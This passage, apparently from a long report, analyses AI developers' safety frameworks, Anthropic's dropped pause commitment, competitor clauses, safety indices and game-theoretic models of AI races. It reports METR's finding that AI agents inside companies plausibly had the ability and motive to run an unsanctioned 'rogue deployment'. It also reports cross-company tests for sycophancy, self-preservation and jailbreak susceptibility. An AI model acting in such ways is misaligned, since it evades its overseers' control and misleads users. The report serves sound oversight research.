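Asked whether these commitments are "vague and weak", Karnofsky largely agrees. He describes them as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, not an ambitious attempt to solve the coordination problem, and thinks both their benefits and their drawbacks are fairly small. But he expects that if Anthropic found strong assurance against catastrophe from misaligned AI, it would be quite public about it and would offer to share privately what it could not publish. He thinks that if every leading company did the same, the commitments could do a lot to prevent a race to the bottom. He also doubts that frontier AI is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer mutual restraint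 but fears being the only one to hold back. In his view, some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the scenario in which all competitors have strong safety measures is unlikely to arise soon.

### Freedom to pause in other cases

Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even when it has not promised to. It made this explicit in April 2026, after readers asked for clearer wording. In the July text, Anthropic goes slightly further and says it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even outside the three scenarios. Critics could quote this if Anthropic never considered a pause, but the company would keep its word even if it considered one at length and decided against it.

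*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November, in a filing for its planned share listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that it did not think the model met the threshold but that this judgement was uncertain.

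It is unclear whether this activates the matching commitments. The lead scenario covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently" develop, so a finding about future models could satisfy the first part of the trigger. But Anthropic did not name the models or say when it expected them, and it was still "evaluating the implications". The lead scenario also does not apply if a competitor is close behind.

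According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security work could keep up with development. It apparently did not wait for rivals to meet any condition. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which the chief executive announced the pause, describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic thus seems to have used its freedom to pause, without claiming that its policy required it to.

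The decision is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back when it has not promised to. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would hold back over the danger that defines a highly capable model, which is that AI speeds up AI research. That research happens inside the company, where people can still use a model that is withheld from general release. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

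### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic has replaced the promise mainly with duties to explain itself. It publishes Risk Reports, which cover all its public models and any internal model that it thinks could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For each danger, Anthropic must assess the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards, discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This makes it harder for Anthropic to obscure a growing danger by comparing itself with rivals.

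The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve each report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust must approve a report themselves only if marginal risk played "a major role" in the decision, and Anthropic does not say who judges whether it did.

The published evidence suggests that Anthropic has not yet relied on marginal risk in this way. In the misalignment chapter of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. None of the eight is a comparison with a competitor. When the first report appeared in February, Karnofsky wrote that he thought Anthropic had not yet gone ahead with high-risk systems. As long as the company can argue that the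 absolute risk is low, it does not need the argument about marginal risk.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports part of that case. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that they had not. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

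This result was useful because readers of the public report could not have worked it out themselves. But Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions, or if the trust asks for one. METR also had to let Anthropic redact non-public information from its review, though it kept the right to disclose that there were redactions.

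The other replacement is the Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets itself public goals and grades its own progress. According to its log of changes, Anthropic had launched its "moonshot" security research projects by April and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. It had also planned to build an internal method for bypassing its own chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of all outside participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this in October, almost three months early. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, so this was probably not a token goal, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

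Another goal concerns competitors more directly. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Publishing the framework would meet the goal, whatever governments or rivals then do with it.

### The defence and the criticism

Karnofsky thinks a safety policy works best when its targets are ambitious but achievable. He says the old policy improved Anthropic's misuse filters because its clear standard got many teams to cooperate. It did not help in the same way with preparing for the next level, he says, because those goals were so far out of reach that staff could only try approaches unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", because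 burdensome rules with small benefits can provoke a backlash against safety work in general.

He does not rule out a unilateral pause, and has a private document on the circumstances that might call for one. He objects to promising one in advance, because the right decision would depend on the political situation and on what evidence of danger the company could show. Outsiders cannot check a private document, so it does not restore the assurance that the old promise gave.

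GovAI's assessment was rather negative at first but became more positive. Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options if it could not build the required safeguards. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow.

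Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. If they were right, the rewrite reduced safety less than the wording suggests. It removed the embarrassment Anthropic would have faced for breaking the promise, and Williams and Freund admit that this makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They think a report that calls the risk too high and then justifies the release would cause less of an outcry than a broken promise.

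The sharpest criticism is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In a second post, he writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

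Karnofsky replied that he would always have expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He guessed that the complaints had some truth in them. His answer deals better with whether anyone lied than with the practical problem. As another commenter put it, a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. The matching commitments have the same problem. If all competitors adopted strong safeguards and Anthropic found the resulting delay too expensive, its board could approve a new version of the policy after consulting the trust.

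In comparing careful and careless developers, Anthropic assumes that a careful company stays careful when it gives up the promise to pause. Another objection in the comments is that caution is a matter of conduct, so a developer that speeds up to keep pace with a careless one has become less cautious itself. Anthropic can answer that it keeps its ASL-3 protections and publishes its risks, which a careless rival may not do. That answer is convincing for today's models but much less so for highly capable ones, where Anthropic's own plan falls well short of what it thinks safety requires.

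Critics and defenders of Anthropic's new policy both worry about how others will imitate it. GovAI fears that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their commitments without adding comparable reports. Karnofsky hopes that other companies will copy the policy, and expects them to feel pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's reports. He accepts that the policy does little to prevent perfunctory reports. A commenter worries more that no company will now be bound to show that its risk is low before a release, which could make releasing without such proof look like standard practice.

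### What three developers still promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all make some of their obligations depend on what competitors do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may accept less protection if a rival does less. Anthropic must do more when its rivals are more careful, and it must keep its basic protections against known weapons even if a rival is careless.

The table sorts each company's written statements by whether they depend on what rivals do. A duty in the "unconditional" column applies regardless of what rivals do, although the company could still rewrite it, and it may or may not be legally binding. An aim is something the company recommends, or plans or hopes to do, but doesn't promise.

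| Developer | Unconditional duties | Conditional duties | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Maintain ASL-3 protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons; publish Risk Reports every three to six months; keep a public Roadmap | Delay highly capable models if clearly in the lead, or until it matches competitors that all have strong safety arguments; try to match a better safeguard of similar cost | Meet its industry-wide recommendations, including security near Level 4; achieve its Roadmap goals; "strongly consider" pausing in other cases |
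| OpenAI | Test models for dangerous abilities in its three tracked areas; announce any relaxation under its clause and stay more protective than the rival | Full safeguards for High and Critical models, which it may relax if a rival has a comparable system without comparable safeguards; unclear whether this includes the halt at Critical | Withhold further scaling alone "as needed", as its chief scientist wrote in an essay; help to create an international body that could slow development |
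| Google DeepMind | Judge its safeguards for using models that could undermine human control, or speed up or automate AI research, without comparing them with rivals' | Safeguards against misuse, which it may judge against other public models; security against theft, which may fall below its recommended level if others' security is no better | Reach the recommended security levels; inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk |

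## Whether rivals adopt comparable safeguards, and how a developer would know

Google DeepMind's plan against misuse and Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety both depend on how careful rivals are. Assessments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a few leading companies have broadly similar policies, while several capable competitors do far less. A developer can read what its rivals publish, but it has few ways to find out how well their protections work.

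### How far apart the companies are

The broadest recent comparison is the AI Safety Index of July 2026. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a voluntary survey up to 3 June. Seven outside experts used 37 indicators to grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

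| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

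Among the eight companies in both editions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 1.69 points to 2.19. The three leaders' scores barely changed, Meta's rose, and the other four fell. The institute used two more indicators in July than in December, and the experts choose their own weights, so a change of a tenth of a point means little. But xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point, which is harder to attribute to the scoring method.

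The Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a D+ in existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very powerful AI, and six of the nine companies failed. A rival could therefore have safeguards comparable to Anthropic's and still be badly prepared for loss of control.

### Promises and practice

A company with a strong framework may not follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues, graded only the texts of the twelve frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, but the Future of Life Institute's panel, which also considers conduct, rated Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta makes more explicit commitments on some points, while Google DeepMind uses more optional wording.

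xAI had committed to share the results of its evaluations, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Grok 4 also exceeded specific capability thresholds for cyberattacks in a draft of xAI's framework. The final version, published a month after the model, no longer contained those thresholds.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The results are too old to describe current practice, but they show how unevenly companies document the same promise. On protecting model weights, the average score was 17 percent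 and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons to keep security details secret, and some of the sixteen do little model development.

| Assessment | What it grades | Companies | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Policies and conduct | 9 | 2.66 points (Anthropic) | 0.88 (median) | 0.33 (Mistral) |
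| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | The wording of safety frameworks | 12 | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% (median) | 8% (Cohere) |
| Wang and colleagues, evidence to December 2024 | Public evidence that companies kept their White House commitments | 16 | 83% (OpenAI) | 53% (average) | 13% (Apple) |

The percentages are not comparable across rows. Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a demanding benchmark, and they graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. Still, all three assessments found a large gap between the best company and the typical one.

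None of them can establish whether developers follow their own frameworks from day to day. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside checks on compliance are still limited, partly because there is no standard external audit. Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to check. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

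Frameworks also differ in the dangers they cover. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that all twelve included safeguards for released models and eleven included protection of model weights. Only six listed automated AI research as a danger: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Two companies can therefore have comparable safeguards against biological weapons while only one has any plan for automated AI research.

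### Developers of downloadable models

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the four companies in the index without a published framework, have all released models that anyone can download. Unlike Z.ai and Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so anyone who expects those two to adopt comparable safeguards has no promise to rely on.

Some of these companies do safety work without a framework. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with building some safety research into its products and with useful arrangements for responding to incidents. It says Alibaba discloses more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and does safety work in both the team behind its Qwen models and the company's security team. The institute attributes the three Chinese companies' framework ratings largely to Chinese regulation, and it calls leaving existential safety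 entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". It lists no recent progress for DeepSeek or Mistral, and says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

A company's nationality explains little about its grade. The three companies that failed overall are xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French), and Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules.

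A developer of downloadable models also has fewer lasting safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for suspicious use and ban users. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without these controls. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests remains, but a skilled user can remove much of it with further training. The developer cannot correct a flaw in the copies people already have.

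Z.ai could copy Anthropic's safety framework word for word and still not provide comparable protection, because several of the measures would stop working once it released the weights. If a downloadable model could seriously help with a biological weapon, the only comparable safeguard might be to withhold the weights, and the developer would then have to give up its way of distributing models.

The importance of rivals' safeguards depends on how far downloadable models trail the frontier. If a downloadable model matches today's best closed model in six months, the closed model's safeguards delay a determined attacker by about six months. Software companies could use that time to repair security flaws, but it would be too short for most preparations against a new pathogen. Some researchers think China's open-weight developers are catching up, which would shorten the delay.

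### What has spread from one company to another

In a race to the top, competitors raise their standards in response to one another. Safety frameworks are the best evidence that this can happen. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months of Anthropic's, before any law required them to, so Anthropic's example probably had some influence.

Governments seem to have contributed more to the later growth in published frameworks. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. By December 2025 there were twelve, all from companies that had made the Seoul commitments. The summit may not have caused all of the growth, since the companies most willing to publish a framework may also have been the most willing to sign. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the White House commitments, where the six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and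 companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. They recommend that companies report what they did after making a commitment, so that outsiders can tell whether it changed anything.

Legal deadlines may have improved the content of frameworks too. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. When METR compared the texts in December 2025, Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. By July 2026, the institute cited Meta's provisions on loss of control as a constructive attempt, although its panel judged the industry's efforts in that area "entirely inadequate".

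If laws and summits caused much of the spread of safeguards among developers, the assumption that rivals will adopt them depends partly on the assumption that governments will act. A developer that relies on both is less protected than it seems, because if governments fail to act, rivals also lose one of their main reasons to improve.

Weaker standards have spread as well. Anthropic broadened its relaxation clause in October 2024, and within six months Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had each added some comparison with other companies' models or practices to their frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the weakened pledges to pause as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. A commitment is presumably easier to drop once a respected competitor has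 dropped it, though the dates do not prove that the companies copied one another.

Stelling and colleagues combined the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion into a single hypothetical framework. It scored 54 percent, three times the median. A typical company could therefore improve its framework a great deal by adopting measures that its competitors have already published.

Competition only partly explains this gap. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the combined framework scored 75 percent and the median company 20 percent. The best practices there include NVIDIA's regular safety drills, Anthropic's channel for anonymous reports and G42's annual external audits. A drill or a reporting channel costs little and would hardly delay a model, yet most companies had not promised one, though they may have such measures without mentioning them. Stelling and colleagues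 disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped with G42's framework.

### Whether a rival's model has crossed a threshold

Before a developer can use a competitor clause, it usually has to judge how capable a rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. Judging capability is difficult even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards without having determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold that required them. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic explained that such evaluations are "inherently challenging" and take longer as models approach a threshold.

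Anthropic had Opus 4's weights and training records, and could test versions that rarely refused. It would not have these advantages with a competitor's model. A developer examining a rival's closed model may have to rely on the model card or press release, and the rival may have used different tests or exaggerated the results. If the developer runs its own tests through the public service, it may mistake the model's refusals for inability.

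When Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, it could be cautious by assuming that it had and adding protection. If the assumption was wrong, Anthropic had spent money on safeguards that the model did not yet need. Making the same assumption about a rival's model is reckless when a developer wants a reason to relax its own safeguards, because a mistake would lead it to lower its protection in response to a threat that doesn't exist.

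### Whether a rival's safeguards are weaker

Outsiders can see even less of a rival's safeguards than of its capabilities. Williams and colleagues explain that companies may keep some protections secret for security or commercial reasons, and that a model's behaviour may not reveal measures taken before release. Two companies may also get equivalent protection from different methods, for example if one trains its model to refuse and the other filters its model's answers. Companies appear to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to be able to measure a competitor's.

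These obstacles are likely to make rivals look more careless than they are. An outside researcher can trick a rival's model into giving dangerous advice, but will find it much harder to see the monitoring system that later flags the conversation and bans the account, or the locks and access rules that protect the weights.

A developer that has to judge both whether a rival's model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are weaker can be wrong more often than right, even if each judgement seems fairly reliable. Suppose it examines 20 rival models, five of which have crossed the threshold, and its tests are right four times out of five. It would correctly flag four of those five and wrongly flag three of the other 15, so only four of the seven flagged models (57 percent) would have crossed the threshold. If it is also right three times out of four when it decides that a flagged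 model has weaker safeguards, and the two kinds of error are independent, both conclusions would be correct only 43 percent of the time (0.57 × 0.75 ≈ 0.43).

Overestimating how capable a rival's model is, or underestimating the rival's safeguards, can reduce safety under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. Either mistake may lead OpenAI to relax its own safeguards, or Anthropic to conclude that its matching commitments do not require a delay.

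### What cross-company tests have shown

Companies could avoid some of this guesswork by testing one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so for the first time in 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, they mainly tested alignment. Anthropic looked for behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to support misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, more resistant to attempts to bypass their safety training. General chat models such as GPT-4.1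 were easier to misuse. The models tested are now old, but the exercise showed that competitors could examine each other's products and publish unflattering results.

OpenAI and Anthropic's safety test provided little of the evidence that a competitor clause requires. Both companies temporarily eased their external safeguards for the tests, as Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* explains. This let the testers see how the models themselves behaved, but not how well the full set of protections worked for ordinary users. A test of public models also leaves out unreleased ones, and testing a model's responses cannot show how well its developer guards the weights. OpenAI's tests included Opus 4, but an alignment test could not settle whether that model had crossed Anthropic's threshold for weapons.

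The two companies later tried to reach a more formal agreement, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026. A Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have tested the other's commercial models through the kind of software connection business customers use. The agreement would have excluded unreleased models, and both companies would have promised not to keep the other's data.

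Even if they had signed it, the agreement would have left an important gap, because tests of products already on sale cannot confirm what rivals have yet to release. OpenAI's relaxation clause covers a rival that has developed a dangerous system but not released it, and Anthropic's promises to delay depend partly on models that rivals will soon have.

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed testing each other's AI and reached the contract stage before abandoning the talks for unknown reasons, according to Ehsan (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* is an article for investors that relies on another outlet's coverage. Ehsan suggests that a company that lets a competitor probe its model would reveal where its protections fail, and that the competitor could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A rival's written warning would also be damaging evidence if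 the company released the model anyway and someone came to harm. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme, said the liability in that case "would be enormous". That liability could make companies reluctant to accept tests, but it could also make the tests useful, because the results would be hard to ignore.

### What outside evaluators can see

An independent evaluator can examine confidential material without handing it to a competitor. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information such as how staff used those models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

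METR could hardly have reached this conclusion from public products. But OpenAI can't learn from a finding about AI companies in general whether Google's safeguards are weaker than its own, and a developer needs that comparison to apply a competitor clause. An evaluator would have to publish results for each company, or at least share them with the other developers. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded included a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

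The four companies that gave METR access also had the four highest scores in the July index. Developers probably have the least reliable information about the companies they most need to worry about, except when those companies publish their models' weights, so that anyone can test them.

Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of testing and the evaluators' independence. Embedded evaluators, who would have lasting access to a developer, might see more than a visiting team. The industry could also agree on common measurements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a joint standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Those three already have the most similar policies, so a common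 standard would help more if xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral accepted it too.

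## Whether restraint by one company is futile

A developer that cannot rely on its rivals' safeguards can still slow down, or hold back a dangerous model, on its own. Companies that decline to do so often argue that it would be futile. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If one company stops, its rivals will continue.
2. They are close behind, so they will soon build whatever it held back.
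3. They are less careful, so their version will be more dangerous.
4. A company that stops falls behind, and then has less influence on safety research and government policy.
5. Stopping therefore makes the world no safer, or even less safe.

The last step combines two conclusions that need different support. The weaker conclusion, that a pause gains little, holds if rivals continue and are close behind. If a rival is just as careful but three months behind, the public faces about the same danger three months later. The stronger conclusion, that a pause does harm, also requires that rivals be less careful or that the company's lost influence matter, because replacing one careful leader with another does the public no harm.

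When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it relied on the strong conclusion, that pausing could leave the world "less safe", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Chief science officer Jared Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" is less specific. It could also mean that a pause would do little good or would harm Anthropic too much.

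A company still has to weigh the small public benefit of restraint against its own losses if only the weak conclusion is true. If the strong conclusion is true, going ahead is the responsible choice.

### When a pause backfires

Suppose two companies are racing to build a very powerful AI system, and only the first system to be finished can cause a disaster. The more careful company has a 50 percent chance of being first. The risk of disaster is 4 percent with its model as it stands, 2 percent if it pauses for more safety work, and 6 percent with the rival's model. Without a pause, the total risk is:

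(0.5 × 4%) + (0.5 × 6%) = 5%

If the pause cuts the company's chance of being first to 20 percent, the total becomes:

(0.2 × 2%) + (0.8 × 6%) = 5.2%

The company has halved the danger of its own model but slightly increased the overall risk. If its chance of being first instead falls only to 30 percent, the overall risk drops to 4.8 percent and the pause helps.

In general, a pause backfires when:

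(*p* − *p*′) × (*R* − *r*) > *p*′ × (*r* − *r*′)

Here *p* and *p*′ are the company's chances of being first without and with the pause, *r* and *r*′ are the risks from its own model without and with the pause, and *R* is the risk from the rival's model. The left side is the harm from making a more dangerous rival more likely to be first. The right side is the benefit of a safer model if the company is still first. In the case where the pause backfires, the left side is 0.6 percentage points and the right side is 0.4.

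The more dangerous the rival, the less of its lead the company can afford to lose:

| Risk with the rival's model | Total risk without a pause | Chance of being first below which the pause backfires |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | It never backfires |
| 5% | 4.5% | 17% |
| 6% | 5% | 25% |
| 8% | 6% | 33% |
| 12% | 8% | 40% |

If the rival's risk is 5 percent instead of 6, a pause that cuts the company's chance to 20 percent lowers the total risk from 4.5 to 4.4 percent. A change of one percentage point in the estimated risk from the rival's model is enough to determine whether the pause raises or lowers the total risk, and companies have few ways of estimating a rival's risk that precisely.

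Losing influence can increase the total risk by raising *R*, the rival's risk. Suppose the company keeps a 30 percent chance of being first, so that the pause would otherwise help, but its absence from research and policy debates lets the rival's risk rise from 6 to 6.5 percent. The total risk is then 5.15 percent, which is higher than it would be without the pause.

All of this depends on the assumption that only the first system is dangerous, which could be roughly true if that system were powerful enough to prevent or control later ones. If both companies eventually finish, and either system can cause a disaster independently of the other, the total risk is 9.8 percent without the pause and 7.9 percent with it, however late the careful company finishes. The strong conclusion is therefore much harder to defend for a danger such as loss of control, if each company's system can escape by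 itself.

### Models of AI races

The example treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but a rival may speed up or slow down in response. Economists and philosophers have built models of AI races that allow for this.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. The teams also have a level of "enmity", *e*, which ranges from 0, where they do not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

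Each team picks the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others do. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), or full safety if that number is above 1. Here *e* is the enmity between teams and µ is how much skill matters. More teams and more enmity therefore make a disaster more likely. A larger µ makes it less likely, because a team gains less by neglecting safety.

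The surprising result concerns information. When every team knows every capability, the leading team sets its safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to full safety. A team with a narrow lead takes few precautions. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
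| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing that a rival is close can make a team more reckless. Ignorance is always safest, but when µ and enmity are both low, full information can be safer than letting each team know only its own capability.

In the model, a team would not want to be more careful alone, but its caution can still reduce the risk. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, all the teams choose the same safety level. If one of them then adds a little more, it loses some races to rivals that are as safe as it used to be, and the races it still wins become safer. The total risk falls slightly, but the team is less likely to win. Its reason for not adding safety is therefore self-interest rather than futility.

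#### When rivals can respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once, so they cannot reward a rival for holding back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and decide when to stop for good. The danger grows with the leading company's technology, and no new danger arises once both have stopped. When the danger is high enough compared with the profits from going further, each company would rather stop if the other does too.

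If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and find it best to stop too. If they learn too slowly that the other has stopped, both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

This is consistent with the earlier finding about information because the two models involve different kinds of information. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how capable their rivals are and cut their own precautions, whereas companies in *Racing to Ruin* learn whether a rival has stopped and can then stop too. Even in the later model, learning this sooner does not always help, because at middling levels of trust each company may be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first.

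In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow companies to pause and resume. They assume that safety knowledge advances at a steady rate and that the danger depends on how far the leading company's capabilities are ahead of it. They compare racing at full speed with "pacing", in which tied companies hold back once they reach the limit of what is safe. In their model, only racing is stable when the risk is low, either pattern can be stable when it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable when it is high.

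In the pacing pattern, a company that is clearly ahead may pause while its rival is still racing to catch up, because a disaster would end the leader's own profits too. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

These results weaken the premise that rivals will continue if one company pauses. Rivals probably will continue if the danger is low, but a pause would then prevent little harm. If the danger is high, they have their own reasons to stop. The question is harder when a careful company sees great danger and its rival sees almost none. The two papers mostly assume that both companies understand the danger in the same way. *Racing to Ruin* comes closest to addressing this case, since it considers that a company may face a rival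 that never stops. If both companies think such a rival is likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that because a catastrophe would hurt every player, the harm cancels out when a player decides whether to race, and the decision depends on the fear of coming second. But the harm can cancel out only if a player expects about the same loss from catastrophe whether it races or waits. That comes close to assuming that waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, which is the claim in dispute.

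The outcome also depends on how much a player loses by coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose between racing and a moratorium. A country gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 minus *W* if it loses safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is small, self-interest may favour the moratorium, because a country loses little by letting the other win. Companies that expect the winner to take nearly the whole market would have less reason to hold back.

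#### How much one company achieves

Gan estimates directly what one company's restraint would do. In his baseline, three companies each put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. He then has one company cut its share and calculates how the other two respond:

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only this company holds back | Risk if all three do | Part of the joint gain achieved alone |
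|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Acting alone is much worse than acting together, but a fall in risk from 75 to 57 percent is a large benefit. Most of that fall does not depend on the rivals' goodwill. If they had kept their research share at 50 percent, the risk under the model's formula would still have fallen to about 61 percent.

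The figures are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a scenario and is the upper end of the range Gan considers. He also assumes that every company's system adds to the danger and that all three companies are equally careful. The model gives a reason to doubt the weak conclusion, but it cannot test whether a pause does harm by letting a reckless rival take the lead.

If one of three competing companies slows down slightly, the other two will slow down too, but only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each company would keep without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

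In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A company that holds back might therefore encourage its rival to be careful, but it might also become less careful itself once it fell behind. A simplified game with little at stake is only weak evidence of how executives would behave.

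### Models that developers held back

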